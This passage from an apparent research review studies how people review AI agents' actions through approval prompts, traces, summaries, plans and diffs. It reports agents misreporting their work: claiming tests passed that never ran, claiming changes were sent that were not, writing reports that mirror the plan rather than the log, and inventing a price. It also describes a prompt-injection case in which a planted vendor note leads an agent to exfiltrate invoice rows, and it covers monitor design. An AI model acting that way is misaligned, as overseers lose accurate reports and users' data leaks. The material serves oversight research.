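Wu, Yang and colleagues measured these rates after asking participants about their privacy concerns, to make them more careful. Every permission question also carried a warning that the agent or the tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. But the assistant was imaginary and no one's data were at risk, which could have made participants more willing to grant permission. The study cannot show which influence was stronger.

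Participants' mistakes depended on how sensitive the data sounded. They shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of cases where the tool did not need it, but withheld their social security number in 46% of cases where the tool did need it. They were similarly reluctant to share passport details and a child's name. Refusing to share a child's name may be reasonable even if a booking fails as a result, and Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest that a made-up name would sometimes work. But sensitivity is a poor guide to which requests are unnecessary, because tools can request mundane information they don't need and often can't work without sensitive information.

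Many of these unsafe approvals would have hurt nobody. Sharing a workspace name with the wrong tool is much less harmful than wiping a disk. Participants permanently allowed 17% of the unneeded items that they themselves had judged unnecessary, so some evidently did not mind sharing them. The study measures whether people kept sharing to a minimum, so an approval it counts as unsafe can be a deliberate choice.

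### Private facts in a message to the wrong reader

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) asked participants what they considered harmful. Each of the 300 US adults in the study was given an everyday writing task, such as updating colleagues on their life or answering their mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message from the background information provided, then read one written by an agent and said which they preferred, or whether both were good. After they had answered, the researchers pointed out the private facts in the agent's message and asked how harmful it would be to reveal them.

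The agent's update for colleagues mentioned the writer's money troubles, its reply to the mother disclosed confidential business, and its public post for a therapist described a patient's recovery. Participants had the full text and knew who would read it, yet 48.0% preferred the agent's message to their own or thought both were good. The rate of disclosures that participants rated as harmful was 15.7% in their own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who strictly preferred the agent's message had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too.

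The participants' own drafts make this result convincing. People often accepted a fact in the agent's draft that they had left out of their own, so many of them must have known, or at least acted as if they knew, that it did not belong. Most explained their choice by the tone or wording of the messages. Only 28.3% chose their own, more private draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Some of the others also made the safer choice, but only because they disliked the agent's style.

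Zhang and colleagues asked participants which message was better, a question that invites people to think about quality. An approval prompt asking whether to send this text to these readers might have produced more refusals. Being told about a leak may also have led some participants to rate it as more harmful than they otherwise would. Still, the result is the closest available to the bakery owner's situation, in which an agent has written a polished email and she has to notice the one sentence that should not be there.

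### What the missed requests share

The requests that people missed most often were harmful because of a fact outside the request itself. Running `npm run analyze` is dangerous only if the stored script is. Whether a workspace name is unnecessary depends on what the tool does, and the mother's email is a leak only because of who she is. Reviewers need no such background to judge a countdown timer or a command that wipes a disk. Outside facts matter most for cumulative violations, where the harm comes from combining a request with earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on these violations with 80 volunteers.

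Missing information explains only some of the misses, because the decisive fact was often on the screen. The game displayed the malicious script, the subscription page had a data-sharing notice directly above the button, and the private facts were in the text of the messages. But these requests looked like ones people approve all the time. Reviewers also made the opposite error. Players blocked harmless deletions, and survey participants withheld a social security number that the tool needed. People seem to check whether a request looks alarming, which is quick and often works, and only sometimes consider what it would do in the particular case.

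A reviewer of this kind catches some harmful actions more reliably than others. If an agent misunderstands an instruction and proposes to delete the bakery's accounts, the owner has a fair chance of noticing. She is less likely to notice that an email to a plausible contact has last year's staff salaries attached, even though the email can't be unsent and a deleted folder may have a backup. Attackers can also disguise harmful actions. In the game, hiding an attack behind an ordinary script name nearly doubled how often it got through.

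The scoring probably exaggerates the difference between obvious and subtle harms. Reasonable people disagree about opening an account or letting an agent read a settings file, so disputed cases like these have more "misses" because some participants reject the researchers' answer. Scoring doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because Zhang's participants approved disclosures that they later called harmful.

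## Does it help to show the action's details, history and consequence?

The bakery owner might notice that an agent has attached staff salaries to her email if the prompt tells her where the attachment came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested such prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026). Their volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests when the prompt gave only a short description, and 24% when it also gave the exact action, the user's original restriction and the relevant history, organized around the action's consequence. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The experiment was too small to show whether organizing them this way also helped.

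### A permitted email with forbidden contents

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and after reading it the agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would disclose the invoice rows that the user wanted to withhold.

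The invoice case is a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, so displaying the recipient prominently is enough to expose it. In the invoice case, displaying the recipient would probably reassure the reviewer, since the auditor is the right person to receive the file. To catch the violation, the reviewer needs to know what the user ruled out and how the agent made the file.

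### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues built four approval interfaces, each of which adds something to the one before:

- The short description resembles a conventional prompt and says briefly what the agent wants to do.
- The exact-arguments version adds the details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log version adds the user's original restriction and a full list of the agent's steps in order of time.
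- The consequence version contains the same facts as the log version, but connects the relevant steps and states their combined effect in a sentence or two above the buttons.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. The paper doesn't report whether assignment was random, and it doesn't give the volunteers' occupations, so some may have had technical training. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps that involved email and calendars, documents, or purchasing.

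| | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard six-item questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task. Each approval percentage comes from 120 decisions by 20 people.

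### What the extra facts contributed

People who saw the restriction and the log approved 39 harmful requests, compared with 66 for people who saw the short description. They also refused 15 harmless requests instead of 10. Sensitivity calculated from these figures was higher too, so the extra facts helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as making them more suspicious.

The paper gives no interval for this comparison, but a simple calculation that treats all decisions as independent gives a fall in unsafe approvals of between 10 and 35 percentage points. The true range is probably a little wider because each person made several decisions, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Adding the exact arguments lowered unsafe approvals by about 12 points, and adding the restriction and log lowered them by another 11. By the same calculation, neither step alone is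 clearly distinguishable from no effect.

The log version also added both the restriction, which takes a few seconds to read, and a 12-step log, which takes effort, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The restriction may account for much of the benefit, because reviewers can't tell that invoice rows are off limits unless they know the user asked for totals only. If so, products could get much of the benefit by quoting the user's instruction above the buttons. The quote might help someone who wrote the instruction a minute ago less than it would help volunteers judging an invented user's task, but it could matter more when the agent returns hours later with a question.

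With only the short description, people refused 45% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones. About a third of the harmful requests were local. Even if people refused all of those, they must also have refused at least 14 of the 80 cumulative ones (about 18%), which is still a higher rate than for harmless requests. So some descriptions must have contained a clue, or people must have learned something about the restriction elsewhere. Real requests that look entirely ordinary could be harder to catch from a short description than these were.

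*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* allows a rough comparison, because people supervised an agent through a day of email and travel errands with prompts that also gave the details of each action. Those who decided on every action approved about 40% of the unwanted ones, close to the 43.3% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment when reviewers saw the exact arguments. Thirty of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for unwanted actions is 32%.

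People in that study could see each unwanted action in the request itself. More detail about the airport call would hardly have changed anyone's mind, because they disagreed about whether the user would want the call, and the assigned tasks didn't explicitly rule it out. "Summary totals only" is a much clearer boundary, so the drop in unsafe approvals with the restriction and log may not occur when users give vague instructions.

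### What better organisation contributed

The log and the consequence version contain the same facts, but people approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the consequence version. They also refused more harmless requests with the consequence version, 17 instead of 15.

Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, and allowed for differences between people and between scenarios. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8, meaning that under their statistical model the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in that range. The consequence version could prevent nearly 20 unsafe approvals per hundred harmful requests, or it could cause a few more. If the probabilities follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, there is about a nine in ten chance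 that it helps at all. That is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but the estimate is too uncertain for a product team to count on an eight-point reduction. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

The effect on harmless requests is just as uncertain. The adjusted difference in approvals was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5. The paper therefore does not claim that the consequence version keeps the loss of legitimate approvals below five points.

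The clearest gain is in speed. People decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the consequence version than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, which just excludes zero), but they still took twice as long as people with the short description. At the median times, a hundred requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description, 64 with the log and 55 with the consequence version. Few people would spend nearly an hour a day on this, so a product would probably have to reserve the fuller prompt for a small number of actions.

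Comprehension was 5.1 points higher after adjustment, but that interval also includes zero. People's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether the answer was right, fell from 0.164 with the log to 0.143 with the tidier display (lower is better). Part of the fall reflects more correct answers, but there is no sign that the tidier display made people overconfident.

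Other tests of reorganised agent histories also found that they made review easier or faster, but did not establish that they improved decisions. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed two long agent runs. The Atlas tool showed one run as a tree of choices linked to the files those choices produced, and an ordinary chat workspace showed the other. Both included the full transcript. Participants said Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work much less demanding, but these self-reports don't show how many mistakes they would have caught. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. These results caution against reading the shorter decision times in the approval experiment as evidence of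 better judgment.

### Violations that pass through several files

The table breaks down the harmful requests that people approved with the two fuller interfaces. A request can count in more than one row.

| | Restriction and log | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Task of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation depending on several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

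People missed cumulative violations more often than local ones even when every relevant fact was on the screen. With the consequence version, they approved both kinds less often. They also approved fewer unsafe actions in long tasks, where piecing the history together from a log is most tedious. Unsafe approval rates did not differ between versions for violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

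Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much. Suppose the bakery's agent copies staff salaries into a spreadsheet, makes a chart from it, puts the chart into a presentation and asks to send the presentation to a supplier. "The presentation contains a chart from the spreadsheet" is accurate, but the owner still has to find out what was in the spreadsheet. "The presentation contains salary data" is more useful, but she can't see why it is true without tracing the steps. The researchers propose a small diagram of the chain or a step-by-step explanation.

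This is plausible, though the numbers don't show that the consequence version failed on these requests. With 30 decisions per interface, the true difference could be as large as about 20 points in either direction. If the new arrangement had lowered unsafe approvals by the same proportion here as it did overall, we would expect about five instead of seven. People using the log also did fairly well on these requests, approving 23% of them compared with 36% of all cumulative ones. The requests may have contained other clues, leaving less for the consequence statement to add.

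### Four principles for the prompt

The consequence version follows four design principles. Above everything else, it quotes the user's restriction, so that reviewers don't have to rely on memory. The automated part of the study gives some support for this. The researchers built a monitor, an automated checker that follows an agent's steps and compares the result with the restriction. With the comparison switched off, the monitor relied on a general idea of which actions are sensitive. It then recognised 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and raised three times as many false alarms.

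The prompt must show the exact action that will run, taken from the software's own record, not from the agent's description. If the file or recipient changes after approval, the software has to check again. Otherwise someone could carefully read and approve a harmless request, and the software could carry out a different one.

A prompt can show a command's exact arguments and still leave reviewers, especially lay ones, unable to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which runs a stored script, so the command alone doesn't show its effect. The same was true of "npm run analyze" in the browser game. These are reported incidents, so they don't show how often people misread such prompts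 in general, but they suggest that adding arguments to a prompt helps less when the arguments are code than when they are a name and a file the reviewer knows.

The third principle is to state the combined consequence. In the invoice example, reviewers read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the proposed email would transfer it to the approved auditor. The researchers didn't label this a violation in the prompt, because they wanted to test how people judge the evidence, not whether they obey a verdict.

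To write such a sentence, the software needs a record of where each file came from, so the monitor tracks every file's ancestry. When an agent makes a new file, that file's ancestry includes the ancestry of every input file. A renamed or converted copy of the invoice rows therefore stays linked to the original rows. The rule is deliberately cautious, so a file can inherit an ancestor without containing any of its text.

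That caution causes a problem in the invoice example, because an honest list of totals also comes from the raw invoice rows. If the monitor records only where the data came from, the reviewer will see much the same sentence for the permitted report as for the forbidden one. The monitor also has to record whether the agent added up the rows or copied them, and the sentence needs to include this. A reviewer who reads only that a file "was built from" private data might refuse permitted summaries.

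Finally, reviewers must be able to check each claim, because the main danger of the design is that people may believe a consequence statement that is wrong. The consequence version highlights the steps behind its statement and lets people open them. If part of the record is missing, the prompt should show the gap instead of presenting the action as safe.

### When the statement is wrong

All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect one could cause the uncritical reliance it was meant to prevent, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this with approval prompts. Experiments on checking AI answers come closest, and their results are mostly discouraging.

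Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles written for the general public. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a justification written by a language model. People with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about equally well. People with the justification were also fast, but they were less likely to notice errors. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and they kept those explanations in the study. Justifications that always defended the wrong answers would probably have misled people more.

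Both aids were short, so brevity did not cause the problem. The difference was that the original paragraphs gave people evidence to judge for themselves, while the justification came with a conclusion. A consequence statement falls between the two. It reports facts from a record without giving a verdict, but a person or program has already chosen which facts matter.

Highlighting can mislead in a similar way. *HoT* (2025) tested how well people check AI answers when the supporting facts are highlighted in the text. With highlights, people checked answers about 15 seconds faster and correctly accepted 84% of the right ones, compared with 79% without. But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, fewer than without highlights. The consequence version also highlights selected steps, and if the monitor picked the wrong ones, the highlights could draw attention away from the step that mattered.

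This risk remains even when the reviewers are experts. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors planted in an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of false positives but 40% of false negatives. If the same holds for approval prompts, people would be worse at noticing a harm that the statement leaves out than at rejecting one that it wrongly includes.

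Links to evidence don't fully solve the problem either, because evidence can seem to support a false claim. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then read an AI system's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. The system raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the system, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already had doubts may have been readier to see support for the other answer. Still, even specialists who had to read and rate the evidence before deciding often gave up a correct answer.

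Many people reading an ordinary approval prompt would not open the evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people often left source links unopened, and other work in which they engaged more with evidence built into the page. Showing the decisive step in the prompt, next to the claim, is therefore probably better than putting it behind a button. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of studies in which AI systems gave wrong information, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that sources help because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The review also lists cues that have changed people's behaviour, including explicit statements that no data exist, which is some support for showing gaps in the record.

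The harm from wrong statements also depends on how often they occur. In a separate test with scripted cases, the monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. In the experiment with volunteers, people using the consequence version refused 58 of 80 cumulative violations, or 72.5%. If they refused the same share of the violations the monitor detected and none of those it missed, they would refuse about 63% of cumulative violations, about the same as the 64% for people who had only the restriction and the log. This assumption is pessimistic, and the two tests used different cases, but the calculation shows that an occasional missing consequence could cancel the whole benefit of better organisation.

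The monitor did worse with missing records, detecting only 51 of 80 cumulative violations when it could not see part of the agent's activity. A log with missing steps would have the same weakness. With complete records, the monitor did well without any reviewer. When it blocked both the violations it detected and the cases it could not resolve, the share of attacks in which one small open model carried out the harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The number of harmless tasks the model completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

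Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest letting the monitor block clear violations and send people the cases it can't resolve, with a plain statement of what evidence is missing. That would spare reviewers many prompts, but the requests they still received would be those with the least evidence to show them. The experiment did not measure how well people judge such requests.

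## Do summaries of an agent's work help people find its mistakes?

Many people let an agent work unattended and check its work afterwards. Products offer them a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps in text, screenshots or both, and often a summary as well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and five colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, reports three linked studies of such displays. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. Checking something like the price of aquarium tickets takes no special training, but these participants probably knew more than most people about how agents fail.

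### A guessed price for a child's ticket

The researchers first watched people use Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser and shows a step-by-step trace. Participants ran three tasks at once. In one, they asked the agent how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer.

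The failure rate of ten in 12 is for the person and the agent together, because users could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The three in six is closer to a detection rate, but six is far too small a sample to generalise from. The other tasks failed less often, with errors in the outcome of five of ten recipe searches and one of nine pizza orders. In the failed pizza order, the user read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, when the cart held only two.

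Participants who noticed something odd did not always check it. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Others found the trace so long and repetitive that they struggled to resume reading it after looking away.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used them to judge finished tasks, with the full trace still available:

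- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
- The cited summary explained the answer in prose, and clicking on underlined phrases opened the evidence.
- The checklist gave the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

| | Right when the answer was wrong | Right when the answer was correct | Average time |
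|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

People using the checklist caught the most errors without becoming more suspicious of correct answers. But each display came with its own three tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find. The gap of six judgments between the checklist and the flowchart could also be due to chance.

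People also worked longer with the checklist and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. Some found the checklist confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. That confusion may have helped by leading them to check the trace, so the extra reading is as plausible an explanation for the better score as the checklist itself.

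### Why a reasonable process is poor evidence

Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

Participants caught some errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step, but a sensible series of steps can still lead to a wrong answer. To work out the aquarium savings, a careful person would visit the website, look up the prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. The agent could follow the same steps and still be wrong because it had invented one number. In a flowchart, a box for finding the youth price would look much the same whether the agent had found the price or guessed it. This may be why people did worst with the flowchart, though the tasks also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

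Visible evidence similarly reassured people. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see support for every criterion they had thought of. One participant objected that citations only let readers check the path the agent took: "We can only validate by the path they go through." The trace doesn't show better sources that the agent never opened.

In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants who saw an agent carry on after a mistake wrongly expected it to correct the mistake later, so they overlooked where it had gone wrong. The agents' most common error in that study was to describe one action and carry out another, which users could not have detected from the description alone.

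### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

For a controlled test, the Microsoft researchers combined the most useful parts of their designs into a new display. It added a checklist to the trace and linked each item to the relevant text or screenshot. Symbols showed whether each requirement was met (a green tick), unknown (a yellow question mark) or contradicted (a red cross).

Twelve new participants, also employees of a large technology firm, each judged eight finished tasks. They used the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four, and half of the agent's answers in each set were wrong. They could search the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

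| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when a correct answer was accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a slight correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here people caught errors 41 seconds faster, and the typical spread of individual times was about 62 seconds, which gives −0.65 after the correction.

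The published numbers imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new display. Measured accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the ordinary trace. With so few judgments, the true detection rates could still differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The speed gain is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

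The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so they could have used their doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases (4.71 and 4.82). This is a bad sign for a display meant to support oversight, but the interval for the rise in confidence after missed errors only just excludes zero, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study.

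The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which would have reduced any difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

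A later experiment with a more varied group had a similar result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place. The 14 participants came from a university, and half worked or studied outside computing and engineering, in fields such as law and business. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (67.9%) with the tool and 17 of 28 (60.7%) without it. With the tool, confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, and the average time among people who reached the right answer fell from 168 to 130 seconds.

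This test was stricter in one way, because participants who noticed the error but could not correct it counted as failing. The tool let people change a wrong filter directly on the page, which should have helped them correct errors. Some participants still checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were right.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

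Researchers made the Microsoft displays by hand, but in ordinary use the agent usually writes the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

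Any short report has to leave out most actions, so the figure alone does not show that reports mislead. Readers would want more detail when something has gone wrong, but reports omitted a slightly larger share of actions, by about 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Some claims also had no basis. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only text searches through the test files. Another reported sending changes to the shared server when it had not. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common such claims are, because their automated check agreed poorly with human coding.

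Their most relevant finding for the reasonable-process error is that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the plan instead of the log. A reader who relies on such a report may be approving the sensible process the agent intended instead of the one it followed. The sessions all involved programming, and nobody seems to have checked whether agents that shop or send email report in the same way.

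Readers are also poor at thinking of options the agent did not consider. In the aquarium study, only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing such alternatives helps. In that study, 48 novice data analysts each judged two questions, one with a single AI-generated analysis and the other with three or nine analyses that made different but defensible choices.

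The researchers asked participants what they would try next, and only six named a specific alternative. Seeing several analyses reduced the weight participants gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent more than two minutes longer reading and found the task more demanding.

The researchers deliberately chose the most extreme result for the single-analysis display, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a typical result. The experiment supports showing people the assumptions that matter to them, but because none of the analyses was wrong, it does not show that people would then catch a made-up price.

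### Approving the plan first

A plan gives the user a chance to step in before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps. In the study, 248 people from the online panel Prolific each worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both and some could do neither.

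Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. scored the answer as right if the participant trusted a plan experts had rated perfect, or distrusted any other plan. The trust column in the table gives the range across the four groups. The last two columns are for participants who could not edit the plan.

| Task | Original plan | Right about trusting the plan | Correct result, agent alone | Correct result, user approving each action |
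|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 72% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 42% |
| Alarms | Good | 80–97% | 95% | 89% |
| Flights | Good | 82–90% | 98% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 75–85% | 6% | 23% |

Each group was right about half the time overall. Since half the original plans were good, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored about the same. Letting people edit the plan or approve the actions did not improve these judgments.

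The very low scores on flawed plans are partly due to how the plans were scored. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent working alone still produced the correct result 78% of the time, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency trading plan is better evidence because its second trade never happened. The plan put both trades into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit this plan trusted it. The tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan would have looked complete to anyone who had forgotten the rule.

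Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the share of correct currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%. But edits to the alarm plan, which had been right from the start, lowered the share of correct results from about 92% to 79%.

Approving each action is closer to answering an approval prompt. On the Japan task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% when users reviewed its actions, but more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong. On the other five tasks, approving each action made no clear difference to the outcome. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are out of date, though people's readiness to trust a tidy plan may have changed less.

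Interviews with users of coding agents suggest why people miss so much when they review plans. In *Waypoint* (2026), six interviewees described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its plan would work. That is a sensible way to catch a misunderstanding, but it would not reveal that two trades shared one step. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps.

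Reviewers may catch more mistakes when they are asked a question about the plan than when they only read it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced their acceptance of wrong output more than asking what would happen if a step changed, and it did not add to their mental effort. People nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

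### From wrong answers to harmful actions

Reviewers probably make the reasonable-process error with approval prompts too. An agent can give a sensible reason for sending a harmful email, and a reviewer who checks only whether the reason makes sense will approve the email. Ticks or other signs of checking in the prompt could also give reviewers false confidence if they are based on the agent's own assessment.

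The detection rates themselves can't be assumed to apply to prompts that interrupt other work. Participants in the answer-checking studies knew that their job was to judge the answers, they had several minutes for each one, and at least half of the answers were wrong.

Refusing an action is easier than correcting a mistake in one respect, because the reviewer doesn't have to know the right answer. The three people who noticed the guessed ticket price never worked out the correct savings, but if the agent had asked to buy the passes, noticing the guess would have been enough reason to refuse. Some harmful actions are also easier to notice than a wrong price because they look alarming.

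The studies also don't address the harmful steps that a correct answer can hide. Their checklists covered the requirements for the answer. To help reviewers catch harmful actions, the checklists would also have to cover what the agent was not allowed to do along the way.

Better displays may also matter less than when people are involved. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them. If approval prompts work the same way, designers could gain more by limiting what an agent may attempt than by improving how it reports its work.

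## Can people find a fault in changed code or files, and does skill help?

Someone who doubts an agent's summary can look at the changes it made. Products often show these as a diff, which marks what the agent added, removed or altered in a file. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review. The developers in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) preferred reading diffs to the agent's explanations.

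In the experiments below, programmers who examined the work missed at least half of the faults when nothing drew attention to them. Skilled programmers did better than less skilled ones in one experiment but not in another. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people without technical training can find a harmful change in an agent's diff. The nearest evidence comes from studies of smart-home rules, emails, spreadsheets and marketing reports.

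### Faults that pass the visible checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent and six short programming tasks to 36 people who could at least read and write simple Python scripts. In each task, the agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could read it, run it, change it or ask the agent about it. They had to run a set of automatic checks and could hand in their work only once the checks passed.

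The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a hidden fault that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the fault.

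| Task | Hidden fault | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that only touched, one starting as the other ended | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Report each machine's status | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
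| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The task description listed refunds as one of three kinds of charge, so a participant could check how the code handled each one. To find the fault in the first task, a participant had to think of two classes that meet exactly at ten o'clock. This may explain much of the difference, but the researchers had not expected the tasks to vary so much and did not test why they did.

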